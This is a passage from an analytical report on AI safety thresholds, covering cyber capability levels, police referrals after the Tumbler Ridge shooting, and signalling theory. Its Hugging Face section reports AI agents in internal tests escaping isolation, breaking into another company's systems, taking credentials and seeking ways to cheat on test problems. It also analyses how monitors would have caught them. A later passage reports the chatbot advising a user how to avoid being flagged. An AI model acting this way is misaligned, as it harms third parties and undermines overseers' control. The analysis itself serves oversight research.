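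A sudden jump in capability can also exceed a safety margin. Anterola and colleagues cite an outside analysis that put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits, although its lead in finding flaws was less clear. If a developer had set its threshold six months of normal progress below the dangerous level, one release could have passed both. A small reduction in the threshold would not have helped. The developer would have needed a much larger margin or tests at intermediate stages of training.

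A model in training can pass through levels of ability that no released version shows, so testing during training may reveal several smaller steps where comparing released models would show one large jump. Lowering a threshold that applies during development can therefore start safeguards earlier in the same training run, even if the same finished models would cross either threshold. How much earlier depends on how often the developer tests.

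### Why the outcomes are hard to count

The most direct evidence would be a count of harmful incidents before and after a developer switched on a safeguard. OpenAI reported in September that it had strengthened its hacking safeguards with each launch since February, when it first treated a model as High. Its announcement doesn't give counts of misuse or banned accounts before and after any of those changes.

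Counts of banned accounts would be ambiguous anyway, because they can rise or fall whether or not the safeguards work. Suppose 500 people misuse a model each month and the company bans 50 of them. Better monitoring then drives 200 away, and the company bans 150 of the remaining 300. Bans have tripled even though misuse has fallen by 40 per cent. Bans could also fall because attackers had learned to hide.

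Developers also tend to introduce new safeguards along with a new model. If incidents then rise, the safeguards may have failed, or they may have prevented an even larger rise from a stronger model. To tell which, a developer would have to release the same model with different safeguards to similar groups of users, which it could hardly justify if it believed the model was dangerous. Victims also may not know that an attacker used AI, let alone which model.

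Even a perfect count of incidents might not show whether safeguards reduced harm. In the invented example, safeguards reduce the number of incidents over four months from 40 to 28. If the true average were 34 in both periods, chance alone would produce a gap of 12 or more about one time in six. The problem is worse for rare disasters such as biological attacks, because several years without one would be unsurprising whether or not the safeguards helped.

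Anterola and colleagues propose estimating *s* by auditing identity checks, filters and account security separately and combining the results. They warn that the data are scattered across standards bodies, certification laboratories and security reports, and that some may not be public. They expect the incident reports required under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 to improve estimates of harm. Until such measurements exist, the best evidence on whether thresholds matter comes from comparing particular cases.

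### Two hacking models in April 2026

Anterola and colleagues treat the two April models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, as a natural comparison. Only OpenAI had a cyber threshold. Anthropic's earlier policy had put off setting one, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, introduced safeguards, started a trusted-access programme and published its test results. Mythos Preview did better on the network attack. It also solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking challenges and produced five new exploits, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Anterola and colleagues judge that it met OpenAI's definition of High, but it did not trigger anything in Anthropic's policy.

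They conclude that the threshold explains why the two companies responded differently, and that a common threshold would have triggered safeguards at both. The first claim is doubtful. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February, and GPT-5.4 after it, so it already had High safeguards in place before it tested GPT-5.5. The threshold may have caused OpenAI to introduce those safeguards in February, but the April test result mainly confirmed that they should continue. OpenAI had also acted as a precaution, so the April decision is a poor example of a clear test result triggering a fixed response.

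Anthropic, meanwhile, limited Mythos Preview to partners, although no cyber threshold required it to. If it did so because of the model's hacking ability, it reached by judgement the kind of restriction that a threshold is supposed to produce. This restriction may even have been more effective than stronger filters on the other model, which was less dangerous and open to the public. Anterola and colleagues guess that vetted access leaves at most 9 per cent of the danger of public access, while public access with stronger filters leaves 45 to 60 per cent.

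This comparison shows that a developer can restrict a model without a threshold, but not what would have happened if Anthropic had been under more commercial pressure to release Mythos Preview widely. A developer that restricts a model voluntarily can lift the restriction whenever it chooses, whereas one with a published threshold has to apply the rule, change it or openly break it. Two models from two companies are also too few to separate the effect of a threshold from the other differences between them.

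In the formula, *T* depends on what the developer would have done without a threshold. A threshold prevents the most harm at a careless company that would otherwise have released its model to everyone. A cautious company may get the same result without one, in which case lowering its threshold would change its policy document more than its conduct.

### The Hugging Face incident

The incident at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a better test of the safeguards themselves, because real harm occurred while most of them were switched off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, during internal tests of hacking ability, AI agents got round the controls meant to isolate them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained some private data and credentials. No one had told them to do this, and many were looking for ways to cheat on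 test problems they could not solve. Of the 898 problems in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the problems that the agents discussed with one another.

An unreleased research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of this. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group that investigated the incident with METR, attributed roughly 5 per cent of the activity to Sol. OpenAI's account doesn't give the research model's cyber level, but IT Brief New Zealand quotes OpenAI as assessing Sol at High, which is below Critical.

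#### Was the threshold too high?

It is reasonable to argue that OpenAI set its Critical threshold too high. At the High level, its framework requires safeguards against a misaligned model only for large-scale internal deployment, while at the Critical level it requires them throughout development. If the Critical threshold had been low enough to include models like Sol, OpenAI would have needed those safeguards during the models' training and testing too.

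The framework also shows that OpenAI knew in 2025 that a model with High cyber ability might threaten the company's own controls. Among the risks at that level, it lists models that could get past sandboxes or monitoring, if they could also act for long periods without direction. Yet OpenAI applied its strictest rules for development only once a model reached Critical.

There is stronger evidence that OpenAI's existing safeguards covered too little of its work. OpenAI already had monitors reading models' reasoning in many of its most advanced training runs and in a large majority of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in these tests. The tests also ran without the instructions, filters and automatic reviews of actions that came with its public products. Lowering the threshold would not have helped if OpenAI had still exempted its tests.

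OpenAI had a reason for part of this gap. A test of hacking ability is of little use if the model refuses to hack, so testers often switch off refusals and filters. But OpenAI could have kept monitoring and strict isolation in place and still learned what the model could do, since neither has to stop the model from attempting the problems.

Staff also failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the internet in late May and that an alert in June did not stop the testing. In early July the agents caused an outage. The security team, whose leaders did not know that the agents had been exchanging messages, rebuilt the affected system and let testing resume. Lowering the capability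 threshold would not have informed the people who restarted the tests of what the internal team saw in May.

Coverage was therefore probably the bigger problem, but OpenAI's remedy also used a capability level. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol can use tools during reinforcement learning or testing. This is in effect a new threshold below Critical that triggers a specific safeguard. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools and had concluded that it should train its most advanced models without live internet access. Those rules depend more on where and how the company uses a model than on whether it has reached a named level.

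#### Would the safeguards have worked?

OpenAI believes, based on its own retrospective tests, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research does not confirm this, because the agreement with OpenAI limited it to how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

In one of those tests, OpenAI measured how readily a model would attack infrastructure while working on the same kind of hacking problems. The standard ChatGPT instructions and supporting software could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. That is a large effect, but a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when many agents are at work. In a separate simulation without production safeguards, Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56 per cent of runs. If the standard setup reduced that to 0.56 per cent, and one agent worked on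 each of the 198 unsolved problems, the chance that at least one would still try is

1 − (1 − 0.0056)^198 = 67 per cent.

This is only an illustration, because it combines figures from different tests and assumes that the agents act independently. An attempt is also much less serious than a successful break-in. Still, in July a discovery by one agent could spread to the others, and a safeguard that only makes bad behaviour rare needs a second safeguard to catch the exceptions.

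Monitoring could be that second safeguard. OpenAI estimates that the monitors it was using in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a later replay of the recorded activity, in which an expanded system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the break-in.

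Both results are encouraging, but they come from monitors that OpenAI had improved since July. For the investigation, it had used hindsight to tune its monitoring to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. Monitors are likely to do better on attacks their designers have studied. A replay also can't show whether anyone would have responded to the alarm, and the June alert is a reason to doubt that anyone would have.

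A real case from September is better evidence on both points. During a training run, a model used a configuration error to reach the internet. According to Business Today, OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The containment failed again, but this time staff could investigate while the run was still going. One case cannot establish how often the system works, but it shows that wider coverage changed how quickly people responded.

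The Hugging Face incident supports a limited version of the case for earlier safeguards. Monitoring the tests would probably have given OpenAI a chance to stop the agents before they harmed another company. But OpenAI could have applied this existing safeguard to the tests without changing the High or Critical level. And because the agents were acting on their own, the incident doesn't show how much crime a developer prevents by restricting its customers earlier.

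### Whether blocked users go elsewhere

For misuse by customers, the amount of harm prevented depends heavily on *u*, the share of blocked attackers who can't get the same help elsewhere, which a developer has little control over. If Anthropic's tests after the suspension of Fable 5 were right, *u* was close to zero for the disputed ability, because other available models could write the same exploit. In that case, the suspension would have prevented almost no harm, even if Fable 5 had been useful to criminals.

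Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make substitution harder to prevent. A company can restrict a model on its own servers at any time, but it can't withdraw copies that other people have downloaded, and those people may be able to remove the protections. In August OpenAI predicted that many outside models, including open-source ones, would "soon" match the abilities involved in the Hugging Face incident. It gave no date, though the amount of harm a lower threshold prevents depends heavily on when that happens.

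In the invented example, suppose that half of the blocked attackers have no alternative until an open model catches up, and only 5 per cent have none afterwards. The result then depends on how much time passes between the lower threshold starting the safeguards and the open model appearing.

| Open model catches up after | Incidents prevented, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 0 months | 1.2 |
| 1 month | 3.9 |
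| 2 months | 6.6 |
| 4 months or more | 12 |

The lag that matters is in the dangerous ability itself. An open model several months behind the leading closed model on general tests might be less far behind in hacking, or further behind. Researchers could measure the lag more directly by running AISI's network attack on each strong open model, with the same computing budget as the leading closed model, and recording how much later the open model first succeeds.

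Even then, an equally capable open model would not bring *u* to zero for everyone. Running a large model takes computing power and some skill, and a person who tries something on impulse may give up after one refusal. A well-funded criminal group is more likely to switch to the open model. Safeguards may therefore have a lasting effect on casual attackers and a short one on professionals, who would probably do more damage per attack.

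Developers recognise the problem. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of AI safety as "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind acknowledged in its 2025 framework that society would be effectively protected only if all the relevant organisations took similar measures. The common threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose is meant to help with this. If every leading developer had to apply similar safeguards at the same level, a blocked user would have fewer other models to turn to, so lowering the threshold by a given amount would prevent more harm. Any developer that stayed outside the arrangement and released an equally capable open model would still limit the gain.

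### Whether delay helps defenders

Supporters of early restrictions can reply that a few months' delay is valuable even if attackers eventually get the same ability, because defenders can use the time to find and fix flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited. The delay would then prevent some attacks instead of only postponing them.

Whether it does depends on what defenders can do during the delay. Suppose attackers with a new model would cause 10 incidents in the first month, and that repairs then reduce the number by 10 per cent each month. If attackers and defenders get the model together, the incidents eventually add up to

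10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100.

If defenders get the model four months before attackers, they can complete four months of repairs before the attacks begin. This prevents about 34 incidents (10 + 9 + 8.1 + 7.3) and leaves about 66. But if the developer also withholds the model from defenders, and they make no progress without it, repairs start only when the attacks do, and all 100 incidents still happen, four months later.

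The best safeguard for this purpose is therefore to give defenders early access and restrict everyone else. Some evidence suggests that defenders would have many flaws to fix. Anterola and colleagues report that TitanCA, a system of AI agents, found 203 confirmed flaws in open-source software that its developers had not known about. Astra also found two unknown flaws during OpenAI's tests, and the company began reporting them to the software's maintainers.

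Reporting a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the maintainers fix it and users install the fix. Some organisations run old software for years, and a stronger model may find new flaws faster than people can fix the old ones. So the monthly reduction of 10 per cent in the example could be much smaller in practice, or even negative for a time.

Restrictions such as those on Astra can also slow defenders. If most defenders have to wait nearly as long as attackers, they gain little from the delay. A developer that lowers its threshold to give defenders more time would need to show how many defenders it had given access and how many flaws they had fixed before others gained the same ability.

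## Whether lowering the threshold for police referral prevents more violence

AI companies also have to decide how alarming a user's conversations must be before they tell the police. Refusals and bans only take away the model's help, which someone who already has a gun may not need. A report to the police could stop an attack even if the model did nothing to make it possible.

The argument for lowering this threshold rests largely on a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the killer's account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

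### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's automated system flagged her account and sent it to human reviewers. The reviewers had to decide whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police, according to a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her to the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

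Some OpenAI staff disagreed. About a dozen employees discussed the logs, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed two family members at home and six people at the local secondary school, then killed herself. After the police named her, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports that she kept discussing firearms and mass shootings with ChatGPT until February. The previous September, she uploaded a photograph of an ammunition magazine she had 3D-printed.

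OpenAI has not published the June conversations, so outsiders cannot check how well the reviewers applied the rule. Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, which summarises the Mother Jones investigation, reports that OpenAI banned her first account over a discussion of an attack on a famous shopping mall. If that is right, she had named a target in June, though not the one she later attacked.

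### How the criteria changed

O'Leary's letter of February 26 describes a more flexible rule, which OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) repeated in April.

| | June 2025 | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for a referral | An imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| Evidence | Reviewers looked for credible and imminent planning | The user need not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack |
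| Difficult cases | Human reviewers and management | Mental health and behavioural experts also advise |
| Result for the June account | Ban, no referral | OpenAI says it would refer the account |

The standard is almost the same, but reviewers may now conclude that a risk is imminent and credible from less explicit evidence, which lowers the threshold. OpenAI has not published the structured criteria its investigators use, so it is hard to judge how far the threshold has fallen. The word "imminent" is also an awkward fit for this case, since the attack came eight months after the conversations. OpenAI may now interpret the word loosely, or it may have seen signs of a more immediate danger in the June chats.

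OpenAI also applies its rule for police referrals only at the end of a longer process. Automated systems first select conversations, and trained reviewers then dismiss them, ban the user or pass them on for a deeper investigation. If the automated systems flagged 60 per cent of dangerous users, reviewers passed on half of those, and investigators referred 40 per cent of the cases they received, the police would hear about 12 per cent of dangerous users. Doubling the share that investigators refer would raise that to 24 per cent, and the police would still not hear about the other 76 per cent. O'Leary promised that OpenAI would also reassess the thresholds in its automated systems from time to time.

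A new rule doesn't affect old cases unless someone reopens them. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so at least part of the change may have come before the shooting. If OpenAI had then reviewed the accounts it had already banned for violence, it might have referred Van Rootselaar in time. According to the Canadian AI minister's office, the company reviewed past cases after the shooting.

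### From a referral to a prevented attack

OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the account shows that the company would make a different decision, which mattered to a government that had just demanded changes. It does not show that the decision would have saved anyone. OpenAI also reached this view after it knew how the case had ended, when the warning signs were easier to recognise. For a referral in June 2025 to prevent the attack, several other things had to happen:

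1. The report had to reach police who could identify and find her.
2. They had to judge it serious enough to follow up.
3. They needed some lawful and effective action to take, such as removing guns from her home.
4. The effect had to last for eight months, without her getting other weapons or making new plans out of sight.

At least the first step, contacting the police, has become easier. In February OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, and the minister's office says the company has since established one with the cybercrime centre of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

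The police would probably also have taken a report seriously. The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* notes that officers already knew Van Rootselaar from mental health calls. The Bulgarian broadcaster Eurocom reported that they had also temporarily removed guns from her home. OpenAI's reviewers presumably knew none of this. With a report from OpenAI, the police could have understood the danger much better than either did alone.

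Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 in 1,000 users with such conversations later attacks someone, and that police have previously removed guns from the homes of 20 per cent of the future attackers and 1 per cent of the other users. A user with such a record has about a 1 in 50 chance of attacking someone, twenty times the rate for the whole group. That may justify a visit, although 49 of every 50 such people would never have attacked anyone.

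It is less clear what the police could have done. They had already taken guns away once, and that did not prevent the shooting. Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI* reported in July that questions about the family's earlier contacts with police over mental health and firearms remained unanswered. A coroner's inquest may help show whether another warning would have changed anything.

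Authorities can receive warnings about someone and still fail to stop them, as happened in Southport, England, in 2024. The killer of three girls at a dance class there had been referred three times to Prevent, the British counter-terrorism programme. LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears* reports that a public inquiry found he "could and should have been" stopped. The referrals were worth making because they gave the authorities chances to act, but a lower threshold for referral would not have fixed what went wrong afterwards.

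#### Losing sight of the user

Van Rootselaar's second account may have been a better opportunity for a police referral than her first. By the autumn she was asking about real weapons and uploading photographs, which is stronger evidence of preparation than violent scenarios. Any police action would also have had to remain effective for perhaps four or five months, rather than eight. But OpenAI did not connect the account to the user it had banned, and a lower referral threshold has no effect on an account that nobody reviews. According to Narcity, the chatbot advised her on how to avoid another flag.

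Switching to another service can weaken police referrals even when it doesn't weaken refusals. The person may get no better help there, but the first company can no longer see what they are planning. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that Adam Hadley, who heads the research group Tech Against Terrorism, told the inquiry that people can question open-weight models on their own computers without restriction. No company would see those conversations. A ban without a referral therefore removes the model's help, but it also cuts off the company's main source of warning and leaves the police uninformed.

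These losses add up even when each step usually works. Suppose a lower threshold produces 200 more referrals, four of them about people who would otherwise carry out an attack. Police follow up three of those four, find grounds to act on two and permanently stop one. If police also follow up three-quarters of the other 196 referrals, they investigate 147 people who were not going to attack anyone. Many people would accept those investigations to prevent a school shooting. They might think differently if most of the attacks were minor assaults, or if a frightened person died during a police visit.

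### What the referral counts show

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, from a service with hundreds of millions of users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. It also did not say how many referrals concerned threats to particular people or led to arrests. The total therefore cannot show whether the new criteria increased referrals, let alone whether they reduced violence.

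OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news reports as evidence. One is about a farmer in Brazil whom the authorities accuse of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. If those dates are right, his detention began around June 20, so his case cannot be one of the 200 referrals OpenAI made from July onwards. The other report is about cyberstalking in Florida, which is serious but not obviously a violent plot.

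The Brazilian referral may have saved a child's life, though even a conviction would not prove that the man would have killed the child. His lawyer denies that he is guilty, so the referral may also have led to an innocent man being detained for 54 days. The lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's side of the conversation. Without the chatbot's replies, the police might find it hard to tell a plan from a role-play or from answers to leading questions.

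A low number of attacks by people OpenAI has referred would not settle the question either. Suppose that 1 per cent of them would attack someone within a year if nobody intervened. Among 200 people we would expect two attacks, but the chance of seeing none would be

0.99^200 = 13 per cent,

even if the police ignored every referral. Counting over a longer period would reduce the role of chance. It would still leave open how many attacks to expect without police action. Researchers could get some idea by comparing people just above the referral threshold with people just below it, whom OpenAI banned but did not report. The groups would be small, and someone would need permission to find out what happened to them.

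OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, but has not promised to include referrals by country. The most useful figures would be how many referrals police followed up, how many they considered groundless and how many of the people referred later committed violence. Police would have to supply most of that information.

Referrals are easy to confuse with emergency requests for user data, in which the authorities contact the company. OpenAI received 10 of these requests in the second half of 2025 and 28 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. The increase suggests that police are making more use of chatbot records, which could help them assess a threat they already know about, but it has no bearing on OpenAI's threshold for contacting them first.

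### When more reports carry less information

Two referrals a day, spread across many countries, are unlikely to overwhelm the police, but a much lower threshold might. Alexander Rawle, YouTube's head of UK public policy, told the Southport Inquiry that British authorities would be "inundated" if YouTube reported every instance of hate speech it removed. YouTube has an interest in avoiding that work, and hate speech is a much broader category than threats to kill. Still, police with limited staff face the same problem as a company whose reviewers cannot check every flag.

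OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the first half of 2026. That is roughly 300 times the quarterly rate of its referrals for violence, although several reports may concern one user. The high volume is workable partly because NCMEC reviews the reports before sending them to the police. An image of abuse is also itself evidence of a crime, whereas police who receive a violent conversation usually have to work out whether the person means it. A similar clearing house for violent threats could compare reports from several companies and discard weak ones, but it would also collect sensitive information about many people who had done nothing wrong.

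#### The lesson from banks

Banks have to report transactions that they suspect involve laundered money, and regulators can fine them if they miss some. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, argues that large fines can make these reports less useful. A simplified version of the model shows why. Let *p* be the chance that a transaction involves laundering, *F* the fine for failing to report it if it does, and *c* the cost of filing a report. A bank that wants to minimise its costs will file when

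*p* × *F* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*F*.

If a report costs a bank $100 to file and the fine for failing to report a criminal transaction is $100,000, the bank reports any transaction with more than a 0.1 per cent chance of being criminal. If the fine rises to $10 million, the cut-off falls to 0.001 per cent. The government wanted the bank to use its knowledge of its customers to pick out the suspicious ones, but with a high enough fine the bank reports almost everyone, and investigators can't tell which customers it suspects. Takáts suggests lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report to discourage weak ones.

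He finds American evidence consistent with the model, though it is weaker than a controlled test because many other things affect how often the authorities catch and prosecute money launderers. But the incentive he describes could easily arise for AI companies. On September 21, 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for failing to warn the police, and victims' families are suing too. Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has ever applied the duty at the centre of the province's case to an AI company. If the province wins, each missed attacker could cost a company a great deal, while an unnecessary referral would cost it little.

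New laws could have the same effect. Canada's justice minister threatened legislation in February, as BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reported. British Columbia's attorney general has since asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that it holds AI companies accountable. Florida's attorney general wants heavy fines for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. A law that punished only missed referrals would encourage companies to make too many. Lawmakers could reduce that pressure by also making companies publish the share of their referrals that police consider groundless.

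A false positive can do more harm in a referral about violence than in a bank's report, because the referral may send officers to someone's home the same day, while the bank's report may sit in a database until an investigator needs it. On the other hand, OpenAI's reviewers can attach the conversation and explain why it worried them, so police can deal with the most alarming cases first. At two referrals a day, OpenAI also shows no sign yet of reporting indiscriminately.

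#### The lesson from child abuse reporting

American states require professionals such as teachers and doctors to report suspected child abuse, and some extend the duty to every adult. In *Universal Mandatory Reporting Policies and the Odds of Identifying Child Physical Abuse*, Ho, Gross and Bettencourt (2017) compared states with and without this wider duty and found no sign that it led to better identification of physical abuse. Supporters of the wider duty hope that more reports will uncover more abuse.

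This evidence is useful because it covers confirmed cases as well as reports, but it doesn't measure how much abuse the laws prevented. States that adopt such laws may also differ from other states in ways that hide a benefit. The laws change who must report, whereas OpenAI changed how much evidence its trained reviewers need, so the finding is more relevant to a proposal to make every AI company report any alarming conversation than to OpenAI's narrower change.

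### Privacy and people in distress

A referral can show the police the private conversations of someone who has committed no crime. People write violent fiction, describe intrusive thoughts and make threats in anger that they would never carry out. A more flexible rule makes it harder for them to know what might lead to a police visit. Which police receive the report also matters, because some governments treat political opposition as a threat of violence.

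OpenAI replies that its automated systems only select conversations, which trained staff with limited access then judge in context. Users can appeal against a ban, but an appeal is of little use to someone the police have already visited, who may not know that OpenAI prompted the visit. An independent check before each referral would protect users better and would be affordable at two cases a day, provided that urgent cases did not have to wait.

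Fear of a report may also stop people from seeking help. Some evidence for this comes from psychotherapy. After a California court ruled in 1976 that therapists had a duty to protect people whom their patients threatened, many states passed laws about warning potential victims. In *Doing Their Duty*, Edwards (2014) used differences in when states adopted these laws and how they worded them to estimate that laws requiring a warning increased homicides by 5 per cent. This may be because some patients avoided treatment or hid their violent thoughts, so therapists lost the chance to help them.

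That is a surprisingly large effect for laws that concern only people in therapy, so other studies need to confirm it. It also may not apply to chatbots. Therapy can make a patient less dangerous, but nobody has shown that talking to ChatGPT does the same for someone planning an attack. According to Mother Jones, the chatbot gave Van Rootselaar practical answers about her equipment. If such a user stops talking to the chatbot, society loses little except the evidence the conversations would have provided.

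Most people who express violent thoughts are not planning an attack, however, and some of them may benefit from talking. Suppose a lower threshold prevents one killing a year but makes 100,000 troubled users stop confiding in the chatbot. If the conversations would have kept just one of them from killing someone, the benefit disappears. Nobody has measured either effect. OpenAI could put fewer users off confiding by making it clearer that it calls the police about danger to other people, but responds to self-harm by offering crisis resources and encouraging users to contact professionals or people they trust.

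### Responses short of the police

When evidence is weaker, a company can respond with measures that do less damage if it is wrong. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes several that OpenAI announced on October 30. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents who have linked their account to their child's if it deactivates the child's account over violence.

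A parent may know whether there are guns in the house and can act without involving the police. But alerts work only if they arrive in time and go to someone willing to help. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* cites a study by the non-profit Common Sense Media, which tested the teen version of ChatGPT with conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. ChatGPT's alerts to parents often came late or not at all. The study did not cover threats to others, but it suggests that OpenAI should test how reliably its violence alerts reach parents before relying on them instead of the police.

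Refusing dangerous requests more reliably would also help, without exposing anyone to a police visit. HeadTopics reports that in a study by Tech Against Terrorism, ChatGPT refused 48 per cent of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks, compared with 80 per cent for other models. OpenAI could raise that rate without deciding which users are dangerous. Refusals would do little to stop an attacker who already has a weapon and a plan, and a referral may then be the only useful safeguard a company has.

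## What thresholds signal to the public, rivals and governments

A threshold also affects people who never use the model. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, it told the public that the model was dangerous and implied that the company was careful. One could be true without the other, since a careful company may overestimate the danger of a harmless model, and a careless one may release a model it has accurately described as dangerous. Outsiders can't check much of this themselves, so they have to judge by what the company says and does.

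### Costly signals and cheap talk

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an employer might tell able applicants from the rest. In his model, education takes less effort for able people, so a degree can identify them even if they learned nothing useful from it. A signal is informative when the burden of faking it outweighs the benefit. By the same logic, a safeguard that prevents no harm could still show that the company using it is careful.

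Suppose a company pauses work on a model because, it says, the model is dangerous. The pause costs *D* in lost revenue, and being believed is worth *B* in trust and investment. If the company really thinks the model is dangerous, it also expects the pause to save it *A* in losses from accidents. A sincere company gains from pausing if *A* + *B* is greater than *D*, and an insincere one gains if *B* alone is greater than *D*. The pause therefore separates them when

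*B* < *D* < *A* + *B*.

With *D* at $300 million, *A* at $400 million and *B* at $100 million, only the sincere company pauses. If *B* rises to $350 million, perhaps because the company is about to sell shares to the public, both the sincere and the insincere company pause, and outsiders learn nothing from it. The value of a pause as evidence of sincerity can therefore change from one year to the next. Even when only a sincere company would pause, the pause shows only that the company believes its warning, which could still be wrong.

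*Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) showed that statements that take almost no effort to make can still inform, depending on how closely the speaker's interests match the listener's. In the paper's standard example, adapted here, danger runs from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and a company would like the public to believe that the danger is 10 points higher than it is. The most the company can credibly convey is whether the danger is above or below 30. If it wanted to exaggerate by only 1 point, it could credibly use seven grades of danger. If it wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, nothing it said would be informative.

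AI companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate how dangerous their models are. A dangerous model sounds powerful, which may attract investors. But the US government's restriction on Fable 5 in June showed that evidence of danger can also take a product off the market. These pressures may partly cancel out, but the public can't tell which is stronger at any given time.

### How the level changes the message

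An announcement that a model has crossed a threshold is more informative when fewer models cross it. If a proportion *p* of models cross, the announcement carries −log₂(*p*) bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

| Share of models that cross | Bits from a crossing | Bits from a failure to cross | Average per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
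| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 3.3 | 0.47 |

If a developer lowers a threshold so that 9 in 10 models cross it instead of 1 in 10, each crossing gives the public very little information, but an announcement that a new model has not crossed becomes much more informative. The average amount of information per announcement is the same. A High rating in cybersecurity from OpenAI had become less informative by the summer of 2026, because the company had given it to each leading model since February. No OpenAI model had ever been rated Critical.

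These figures assume that the developer gives a definite verdict, but "cannot rule out" is harder to interpret. Suppose one new model in five is truly Critical, and the developer always uses the phrase for those. A model that gets this warning has a 33 per cent chance of being Critical if the developer also uses the phrase for half of the other models, and an 83 per cent chance if it does so for only one in 20 of them. To interpret the warning, the public would need a record of how often such warnings proved unnecessary, which the earlier precautionary cases don't provide.

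### The Astra announcements

OpenAI reached the conclusion in its August warning on the night of August 6, after a few days of results, and published it the next day. The warning included the definition of Critical and a list of new controls, but no test scores. In September, OpenAI gave a firm verdict and described some of the tests behind it.

Press reports differed on whether the August statement meant that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, correctly explained that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical. Park (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Astra at ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, told Forkast readers that Astra had "officially crossed" the threshold. Eleven days after Park's article, Gonzales (2026) placed the model just short of the threshold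 in the headline *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI later confirmed the crossing, but Park's readers in August would have thought it was already confirmed.

The September label was also easy to overstate. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* said Astra was the first model to pose such a risk. OpenAI had claimed only that Astra was the first model *it* had placed at this level. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so its models' lack of a Critical label is not evidence that they are weaker.

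#### What the warning cost

OpenAI's caution required paused work, monitoring and restricted access, but outsiders can't measure how much the company gave up. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* noted that the timing of Astra's release was already unclear, so nobody could tell how many weeks the slowdown added. Some of the slowdown was also a response to the Hugging Face break-in. Earlier that week, OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference had described slowing research to improve security.

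The limits on Astra's hacking abilities are easier to verify, because customers can see what they cannot buy. These limits also hinder defenders, as OpenAI acknowledged to Axios. The label was of little practical use to those without access to the model or a list of flaws to fix.

#### Governments and rivals

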